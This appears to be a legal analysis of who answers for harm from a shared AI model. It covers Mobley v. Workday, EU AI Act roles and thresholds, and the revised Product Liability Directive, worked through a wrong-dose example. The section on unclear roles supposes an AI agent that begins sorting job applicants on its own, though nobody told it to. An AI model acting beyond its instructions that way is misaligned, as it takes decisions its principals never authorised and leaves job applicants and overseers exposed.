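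The clinic could have had a pharmacist check every dose, the firm could have tested its product on dosing questions before selling it, and the phone maker could have told its assistant to refuse such questions. Supporters of the rule can fairly point out that a company can guard against a flaw's effects without understanding the flaw. A deployer that can neither check the answers nor accept the risk can decline to use the model for that purpose.

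But the wrong dose appears only with a rare phrasing. The phone maker could refuse all questions about medicines, but users would then lose the correct answers too. To make a targeted fix, it would need to know what to look for. Fifty clinics that had each seen one strange answer would have the same problem. If they are liable only for carelessness, most could show that they were not careless, and their patients would go without compensation. If they are strictly liable, the patients can collect, but a small practice may owe 1 million for a flaw that it could neither see nor correct. The licensor could correct the flaw for everyone but would face no claim, though it might lose customers if they found out.

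Fifty separate lawsuits could also have inconsistent results. One judge might blame the clinic's staff and another might blame how the clinic set up the software, without either learning that 49 other clinics had the same problem. Defenders of the rule could reply that a clinic can sue its supplier afterwards, and product liability law has long let victims sue the maker of a defective component. But once such claims reach the licensor, the deployer is no longer the only company that answers for the harm.

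### Mobley v. Workday

American job applicants have instead sued the supplier of a shared tool rather than its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday for discrimination.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the laws covered employers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case proceed in July 2024. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand over one of their traditional functions to it, and that rejecting applicants is one of those functions. According to the complaint, Workday's software took part in the decision rather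 than only applying the employers' criteria. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Lin tested Workday's argument with an imaginary case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does so. If the vendor were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers did not intend to discriminate. But Lin said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the software played no part in choosing whom to hire.

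Workday objected that its tools varied from one employer to the next. Lin found it plausible that they shared a discriminatory component, because so many companies in different industries had rejected Mobley. Mobley was unusually well placed to make this argument because he had encountered the same supplier's software over 100 times, while the patient and the phone user each encountered the flawed model only once.

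The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims are that the tools put some groups at a disadvantage, whatever Workday intended. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide age claim, finding a "unified policy" in the use of Workday's recommendation system, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported. On 22 June 2026 the court ruled that, under California law, Workday is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In July Lin refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal on the age claim, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

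No court has yet found that the software discriminated, and Workday denies it. On 10 November 2026 the company asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes Workday calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says the applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little by itself, since most job applications fail anyway, but the applicants will need better evidence that the software caused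 their rejections. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

Even if Workday loses, its customers may still be liable. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) reports that employment lawyers warn that employers remain responsible for bias in tools they buy. The federal employment commission withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025, but the statutes have not changed.

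The legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang expects the agency theory to survive and proposes a test for its limits. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that a vendor is an agent if its tool makes the decision in practice, including when recruiters can formally overrule it but almost never do. Someone who publishes a model's weights is not an agent of an employer who downloads them, so the employer answers for any harm. Chang contrasts Workday with OpenAI, which in May 2025 defeated a defamation claim in Georgia over a false answer from ChatGPT. A journalist had chosen the question and recognised within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, so on Chang's reading the decision had stayed with the user.

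Discrimination law would not help either victim in the running example, but the test can be applied by analogy. Under it, the health-software firm would be responsible if the clinic's doctors almost never questioned its doses. The phone maker could argue that its user, like the journalist, asked the question and decided what to do with the answer, although this user did not notice the mistake. The licensor would probably not be responsible, because it made no decision about either person, even though the wrong dose came from its weights.

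## The case for dividing duties by role, as the EU AI Act does

The EU's AI Act gives each company in the chain, from licensor to deployer, the duties it is best placed to perform, some of which no other company could perform. In the running example, the licensor would explain how it trained the model, the health-software firm would test its product on dosing questions, and a trained person at the clinic would check each recommendation.

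If only one company is liable, a licensor may have to pay for accidents it was not allowed to monitor, or a clinic may have to pay for a flaw it could not find. Dividing the duties avoids both problems, but only if the companies tell each other what they know, because a company cannot test for a weakness it does not know about. How well the division works therefore depends largely on which company has which role and what information each must give the next.

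### Models, systems and deployers

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is the product built around a model, such as a chat app with its interface, filters and instructions.

The provider of a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act's model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include any model that took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information about it to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained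 with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures could spread widely through the products built on it. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The provider of a system is the company that sells the finished product under its own name. Its duties depend mostly on what the product is for. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams, rates borrowers or assists in robotic surgery as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The provider of a chatbot with no high-risk purpose has far lighter duties, mainly to tell people they are talking to a machine.

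A deployer is a company or public body "using an AI system under its authority". The definition excludes personal use, so the phone user in the running example is not a deployer. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and have competent people oversee the system.

One company often has several of these roles. The licensor is the provider of both its model and its chat app, so it must meet both sets of duties. If its personnel department uses the same model to rank job applicants, the licensor is also a deployer and probably the provider of a high-risk system.

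### How a licensee becomes a provider

A company can also move from one role to another, sometimes without noticing. Under Article 25(1), which SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, a deployer, distributor or other company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The two companies may agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
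- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original safety assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its assessed purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably substantial. It is less clear whether the retailer becomes a provider if it only lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting that the vendor supplied. The answer depends largely on how broadly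 the vendor wrote its original assessment, because changes covered by that assessment don't count as substantial.

A company can change a model's purpose without doing any technical work on the model. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company connects a general chat system to its own software, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company has written little more than a prompt, but it is now the provider of a high-risk recruiting system, whether or not the licensor permitted the change. Under the AI LEAD Act, by contrast, an authorised change does not count as a substantial modification.

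The first provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it still has to help the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", and giving technical access for testing.

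A first provider can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful without excluding high-risk uses. A licensor could therefore use a few lines in its terms to keep its own app out of the high-risk category and to avoid the duty to help anyone who ignores those terms. The companies that most need to know about the model's weaknesses might then have no right under this rule to ask about them.

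Article 25(4) partly fills that gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the list by name and made breaches of both handover rules punishable by fines. A supplier cannot opt out of the agreement by forbidding high-risk uses, but it can refuse to supply the customer.

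Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools but not suppliers of general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a developer that publishes its model's weights to have a written agreement with every maker of high-risk products that downloads them. The developer may not know who those makers are, so perhaps a standard document attached to the download would have to serve as the agreement.

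The health-software firm depends on this agreement because it licensed weights, not a finished system. The duty to disclose known failure modes comes from the rule for systems, so the firm should make sure its agreement contains the same promise. It can also rely on the model documentation, which the licensor must keep up to date and which must help the firm understand the model's limitations. If the licensor discovers the wrong dose through its own app, it should arguably add that to the documentation, and the firm would then learn of it.

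### Who counts as the model's provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer places its model on the market, and is normally the model's provider, whether it offers the model through its own servers, through a cloud service, as a download or as a copy on a customer's machines. Another company does not become the model's provider by hosting it in an online repository, and a company that builds the model into a product is at most the provider of the product.

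An exception applies to models supplied outside the EU. Suppose the licensor delivers its weights to the phone maker in California, and the phone maker then sells its phones in France. The licensor is still the model's provider in the EU, even though it never sold anything there. But if the licensor has excluded the EU from distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", the phone maker becomes the provider.

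The rule keeps models from entering the EU without a responsible provider, but it gives the duties to a company that may be unable to perform them. The phone maker would have to document a training process it did not run and summarise data it has never seen. It could ask the licensor for help, but the licensor has just declared that it wants no involvement in the EU. In practice, the phone maker would have to get the documents before agreeing to such a licence or keep the model out of its European phones.

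### The one-third test for modifiers

A company that modifies somebody else's model may also become a provider. The Commission considers this appropriate only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing operations used to train the original model.

Suppose the licensor trained its model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The threshold for a modifier is then 1 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission notes that the number of operations is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the size of the model unchanged, so the health-software firm would reach the threshold only by training on about a third as much data as the licensor,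 or 5 trillion tokens. If it uses 500 million tokens of clinical text, the calculation is:

3 × 10²⁵ × (5 × 10⁸) ÷ (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1 × 10²¹ operations

This is one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm does not become the model's provider.

Many licensors keep secret how much compute they used for training. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the line at a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The health-software firm would still be far below the line. But a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to change the same model would count as a provider, with the extra duties that brings, only if the licensor kept its figure secret.

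A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to count as a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. This implies that the licensor should account for smaller changes in its own risk assessment.

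It can be unclear who made a change when a licensor lets customers fine-tune a model through an online interface but keeps the weights on its own servers. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment but suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, which would favor treating the licensor as the one who made the change. If a licensor develops its model further, or has others do so on its behalf, the result counts as the same model and creates no new provider.

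The European Commission expects few modifications to meet the test currently and regards it as a precaution for the future. In its published answers to common questions, it adds that those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The guidelines do not bind companies or the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

There is no good evidence that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) have been revised since July 2025. Their download page gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and mentions no later edition. Mayer Brown's July 2026 update gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold as the 2025 text, so the dates are probably a mistake.

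### Roles in the running example

The table lists each company's role in the running example, assuming that they all sell in the EU, that the licensor used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model, and that the health-software firm's product is a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, as dosing software generally does.

| Company | Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
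| Licensor, for the model | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Document and evaluate the model, reduce serious risks | August 2025 |
| Licensor, for its chat app | Provider of a system | Tell users that they are talking to AI | August 2026 |
| Cloud host | Supplier to its customers' systems | Make written agreements with customers that build high-risk products | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the product |
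| Health-software firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Assess, document and monitor the product | August 2028 |
| Clinic | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the product | August 2028 |
| Phone maker | Provider of a system that is probably not high-risk | Tell users that they are talking to AI | August 2026 |

The same wrong dose therefore falls under very different rules in the clinic and on the phone. The health-software firm will have to assess the risk that its product gives a wrong dose. The phone maker, which sells a general assistant, will probably never have to, as long as it excludes medical and other high-risk uses. Some users will ask the assistant about medicines anyway. Only the licensor has a duty to look for serious flaws in the model behind those answers, and a rare dosing error may be too small to count as a systemic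 risk.

Supervision is also divided. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the model. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, it also supervises the licensor's chat app, because the licensor developed both the app and the model. National authorities supervise the health-software firm, the clinic and, in most cases, the phone maker. If a national authority suspects that the chat app breaks the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. During that time, another national authority could be examining the same flaw in the phone maker's assistant.

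### What applies in December 2026

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

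The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for products such as medical devices. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for those products. The main reasons EU lawmakers gave were that the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. The postponement also covers Article 25's rules on changing roles, handing over information and making written agreements, because they are in the same chapter.

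If the wrong dose harmed the patient today, only the licensor would have substantial duties under the Act. The health-software firm would have to comply with medical device law, but not yet with the Act's high-risk rules. For now, the Act in practice comes closer to regulating the licensor alone than to dividing duties among the whole chain.

The delay could last longer for products already on sale. If the firm lawfully sells one copy of its product before August 2028, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Nobody has settled whether replacing the underlying model is such a change. If it is, the firm would have a reason to put off installing the licensor's corrected version of the model, because installing it could bring the whole product under the rules.

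The firm may also have fewer duties in future than it has under the Act now. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well. In those areas, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including those in Article 25.

### Unclear roles

Critics can object that companies do not stay in the roles lawmakers assign them. Schnurr imagines a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Its recruiters still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether the company has changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. The same question arises for a university whose teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers.

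If the threshold for becoming a provider is low, thousands of ordinary employers and schools could take on duties written for software companies, but if it is high, a company can avoid those duties by describing a ranking tool as a writing aid. Schnurr worries more about the low threshold. His paper appeared in a series by CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies would all benefit from a narrow reading, though Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the paper's conclusions.

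AI agents make it harder to assign responsibility. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start sorting job applicants as one step in a larger task, although nobody told it to. Article 25 assigns responsibility to the company that changed the system's purpose, but in this case no company did. Schnurr leaves the question open and asks for more guidance. Plausibly, the employer should be responsible if it gave the agent access to the applications, because it could have withheld that access. But the employer may not have known what the agent could do, especially if the vendor added abilities in an update.

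Supporters of dividing duties by role can reply that every legal category has borderline cases and that guidance can settle many of them. As of June 2026, the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The postponement gives the office time to finish them, but until then a licensee has to make an educated guess about its role.

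### Small changes that cross no threshold

A series of companies can also change a model a great deal without any of them becoming its provider. Suppose three companies adapt the licensor's model one after another, each using 20% of the original number of operations. Together they use 60%, but each is below a third. The guidelines' section on modifiers compares a single modification with the original model and gives no method for adding up successive modifications. For now this case is mostly theoretical, since few companies can afford even one modification on that scale.

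A more realistic problem is that a small amount of training can make a model much more dangerous. The health-software firm's fine-tuning was ten thousand times too small to make the firm the model's provider, but it could still have introduced a dosing error or weakened the model's safeguards. The Commission could in principle look beyond the number of operations, because the underlying test is whether the change was significant. But this seems unlikely, because its published answers present the one-third figure almost as a fixed rule.

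The rules for high-risk systems cover part of this gap. The health-software firm will have to assess its whole product, including any errors it introduced. But a company that strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the new weights may not be selling a system. In that case, it is neither the provider of a system nor, under the one-third test, the provider of a model.

Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared ways to reduce the risks of modifying AI models in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). Governments could regulate the modifiers directly, but there are so many that the rules would be hard to enforce, and they might discourage useful work. Governments could instead require the original developers to reduce the risks, for example by limiting what customers can change, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. The researchers expect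 that rules for the original developers will be necessary, and think direct rules may also be justified for modifiers that can raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Limits on customers' changes do little once a licensor has published its model's weights.

Small changes can also cause trouble even when each company changes only its own product. Schnurr describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its system with newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same risk score now means something slightly different, so the alarm system may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. The update was probably not a substantial modification, because the vendor had planned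 for it. Each vendor may have met its duties, and the hospital may be the only one able to notice the problem.

### Fines without compensation

The Act's fines can be much larger than the losses in the running example. A licensor with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaching its duties as a model provider, while the two victims have lost 2 million between them. But the fine punishes a breach of duty, whether or not anyone was hurt, so a licensor that evaluated its model properly and still missed the rare phrasing has broken no rule and pays no fine.

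When the AI Office fines a company over a system the Office supervises, the money goes into the EU's budget, not to the victims. The Commission states that its guidelines on models do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". A court deciding who must compensate the patient can therefore treat the health-software firm as a manufacturer, even though its fine-tuning fell far below the one-third threshold.

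Defenders of the Act can answer that it is meant to prevent accidents, and that other laws compensate the victims. The duties may still help a victim who sues under one of those laws. The patient could ask the court to make the licensor and the firm disclose the documents they had to keep, and a missing risk assessment would be useful evidence of carelessness. The phone user would have less to ask for, because the phone maker never had to write a risk assessment.

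## The case for holding the whole supply chain jointly liable

The patient and the phone user get nothing from the AI Act's fines, so each must claim the 1 million under another law. Under a revised EU directive on product liability, which applies from 9 December 2026, an injured person can claim the whole loss from the company that made the product, the company that made the defective part inside it, or both. Whichever company pays can then try to recover the other's share.

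A patient who receives a wrong dose may not know whether the error came from the licensor's weights, the health-software firm's fine-tuning or a setting at the clinic, and each company has a reason to blame the others. If the law makes only one of them liable, a patient who cannot show that this company's layer failed gets nothing. Supporters of joint liability think the companies should bear the cost of that uncertainty because they have the test results and logs, chose to do business with one another, and could have agreed in advance how to split a loss.

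This kind of joint liability applies only to the companies involved in a particular injury, so the patient cannot sue the phone maker, even though its product contains the same flaw.

### Models as products and components

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law, which could cause problems when several companies use the same model. If the licensor released its weights in 2025 and the health-software firm launches its product in 2027, the new rules clearly apply to the firm, but the licensor may argue that they don't apply to its own part of the product. The rest of this section assumes that the model and the products built on it all reached the market after 8 December 2026.

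Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now lists it as one. Its recitals, explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, add that this holds whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It does not mention models, but a component can be any "tangible or intangible" item built into a product or connected to it, which should include a set of weights. If the licensor keeps the weights and sells access to them, its service also counts as a component, provided that the product could not perform one of its functions without it. A licensor therefore cannot avoid liability merely by selling access to its model instead of handing over the weights, or the reverse.

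The licensor may have a better argument in the same recital, which excludes information, such as e-books and media files, from the definition of a product. It could compare the wrong dose to a misprint in a medical handbook. The comparison is weak, because a handbook does not work out an answer for a particular patient, and recital 32 would hold manufacturers liable when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. But phone assistants mostly produce text, so courts will have to decide how far the exclusion reaches.

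### The companies a victim can sue

Article 8 makes manufacturers liable for their defective products, including any defective components they built in. The health-software firm sells its product under its own name, so it is a manufacturer no matter how little it trained the model. This rule avoids both the AI LEAD Act's difficulty with authorised fine-tuning and the AI Act's one-third test. The licensor is also liable if a defect in its component made the firm's product defective.

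The clinic only uses the product, so the patient would have to sue it under national law and would normally have to prove carelessness. Even if a doctor should have noticed the wrong dose, the two manufacturers would owe the patient the same amount, because Article 13 lets a court reduce it only for the victim's own fault. The cloud host is probably a distributor of the unmodified model. If the copy it hosts hurt someone and no responsible company in the EU could be identified, the host would be liable only if it failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request.

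A component maker has one defence that a product maker lacks. Under Article 11(1)(f), it is not liable if it proves that the defect comes from the product's design or from instructions the product's maker gave it. A licensor could use this defence when its model is adequate for general use and a customer relies on it for drug doses without checking its answers. The defence should fail in the running example, because the wrong dose is in the model's weights. Even so, the licensor might argue that the component was never defective, because the public does not expect a general-purpose model to get every dose right. That argument would be weaker if the licensor had marketed the model to health companies. A warning in the licence would not be enough, since under recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its possible side effects.

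### Disclosure and presumptions

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. Articles 9 and 10 make this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure.** Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to hand over relevant evidence. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose, though the court must protect trade secrets.
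- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant withholds such evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Presumed cause.** If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex cases.** If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example.

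The defendant can rebut each presumption. The Directive's disclosure rules also give the patient a practical reason to sue both companies, because they apply only to parties to the lawsuit. A patient who sues only the health-software firm can get that firm's tests but has no right under the Directive to the licensor's.

Proof of a defect in one victim's case may also help another victim. The European Parliament and Council wrote in recital 30 that a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Identical copies of a model's weights resemble a production series more closely than most physical goods do. However, the recital discusses products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, and a phone assistant may not qualify. A fine-tuned copy is also no longer identical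 to the original.

### The running example in figures

The table shows what each company could owe, assuming that both victims prove their cases.

| Company | Patient's loss of 1 million | Phone user's loss of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Licensor | Up to 1 million, as component maker | Up to 1 million, as component maker |
| Health-software firm | Up to 1 million, as product maker | Nothing |
| Phone maker | Nothing | Up to 1 million, as product maker |
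| Clinic | Nothing under the Directive, but possibly liable for carelessness | Nothing |
| Cloud host | Nothing | Nothing |

Each victim can collect 1 million once. The patient probably knows the firm's name and may not know the licensor's, so suppose the patient sues the firm alone and collects the full sum. The firm then seeks recourse from the licensor. Article 14 leaves the division to national law. If the court blames the weights alone, the firm recovers the full 1 million. If the court decides that the firm should have found the error by testing its product, and assigns it 30% of the blame, the firm recovers 700,000.

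Suppose the phone user also collects from the phone maker, and a court assigns the phone maker 10% of the blame. The phone maker recovers 900,000 from the licensor. The licensor has now paid 1.6 million of the 2 million, although neither victim sued it. Had the victims sued the licensor first, it would have paid 2 million and claimed 400,000 back, leaving it with the same 1.6 million share.

The order matters when one of the companies runs out of money. If the firm has only 400,000, the patient can collect that and get the other 600,000 from the licensor. If the licensor is bankrupt, the firm bears the whole loss, including the licensor's 70%.

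Under Article 12(2) of the Directive, a manufacturer has no recourse against a software supplier that was a small enterprise when it released its component, if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. A leading AI developer is too large to benefit, but a phone maker that licensed its model from a 12-person start-up on such terms would bear the phone user's loss alone.

### Control over a model on someone else's servers

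A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control.

This makes no difference to the licensor in the running example, because the wrong dose was in the weights from the first day and the licensor cannot argue that the flaw arose later. Control matters when a model that was safe on release becomes unsafe. Suppose the model's answer about a drug was correct until regulators halved the recommended dose. A licensor that still controls the model may be liable for failing to update it.

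The Directive defines control broadly. Manufacturers have control if they can supply updates "themselves or via a third party", or if they authorise or consent to someone else's changes. Amazon Bedrock fits the third-party wording well, because the developer delivers a new version and AWS installs it. A copy on the licensee's own servers is a harder case, because the licensor may be unable to see that copy, change it or switch it off, as Anthropic told the judges in its dispute with the Pentagon. But the definition requires only the ability to *supply* an update. Read literally, it covers a licensor that can send the customer a corrected version, even if the licensor has no access to the customer's copy.

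Recital 51 softens this. Under it, a manufacturer would not be liable for a missing security update when it cannot control installation, for example because the product's owner did not install an update the manufacturer had supplied. If courts apply the same reasoning to licensed models, the licensor would have to offer the new dosing information promptly, and a licensee that ignored it would be liable for the outdated answers. That division would be sensible, because each company would be responsible for the step that only it can take. No court has yet had a chance to rule on the question.

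Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for licensors. The licensor authorised the change by giving the health-software firm its weights for that purpose, and authorising a change is the other way of having control. If the original model gave the right dose and a substantial change through fine-tuning introduced the error, the licensor might be unable to argue that the defect arose later. It could still try to prove that the error came from the design of the firm's product. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another company's component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. This may protect a company that publishes weights without saying how people should change them, but probably not one that sells a licence for fine-tuning.

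Control also affects the defence that nobody could have found the flaw. Article 11(1)(e) excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, including knowledge gained while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. If no test available in January would have revealed the rare phrasing, but researchers published one in March and the phone user was hurt in May, a licensor that still had control would probably lose this defence.

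A licensor could try to limit its control by delivering one fixed version and promising no updates, since the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide them. But this would make the product less safe, and it would not remove liability for flaws that were there from the beginning.

### Losses outside the Directive

Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover property used exclusively for work, or any data used for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not give rise to a claim by themselves. Jake Moffatt could not have used the Directive to recover the price of an airline ticket, and the applicants suing Workday could not use it to claim for lost jobs. Hugging Face could not use it either, because it is a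 company.

Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects and the software's developer is not. A business that gives its model weights away may still be acting commercially, since the Directive covers products supplied "free of charge". Whether the exemption covers a model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss may depend on how closely a court connects the free release with the company's paid services.

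The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of these gaps. It would have covered claims based on carelessness, including those against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The patient could have used it against the clinic. Stanciuc reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

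On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament over whether to revive the withdrawn AI liability proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules. The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute counts Axel Voss, a German from the centre-right, among the members who see gaps in the law.

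Van Sparrentak's comparison with a charger is weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December the Product Liability Directive will apply to an AI product that injures its user, just as it will to a charger. But the AI Act provides no compensation, so Kokalari's reply does not help victims whose losses the Directive excludes. Harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in, is the best argument for a new law.

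### Late national laws

A directive does not apply directly between a victim and a company, so each EU country has to write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many countries will miss it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), published in late summer, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain).

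Germany has since enacted its law. Its parliament passed it on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article by an Austrian software developer. As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A victim in a country that is late in passing its law may have to rely on the old national rules for now.

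The national laws are supposed to give victims the same protection, but they differ on several points that affect AI. Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, so a licensor there could not escape liability by arguing that the phrasing was rare. Germany keeps the defence for most products. Reed Smith also notes that Finland and Sweden use milder wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption, which may conflict with the Directive. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reported in an August 2026 update that the German and Slovak drafts left out the rule on small software suppliers. The German government considered the rule unnecessary because companies can already agree to such waivers.

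### Component suppliers in US law

American courts have long had a rule for companies that supply parts. Its usual statement is in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. A supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a sound part if it participated substantially in integrating that part into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Giving the buyer technical advice does not by itself count as substantial participation.

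The first ground would cover the wrong dose in the licensor's weights. The second would apply if the model generally worked well but the licensor's engineers had helped design an unsafe dosing feature.

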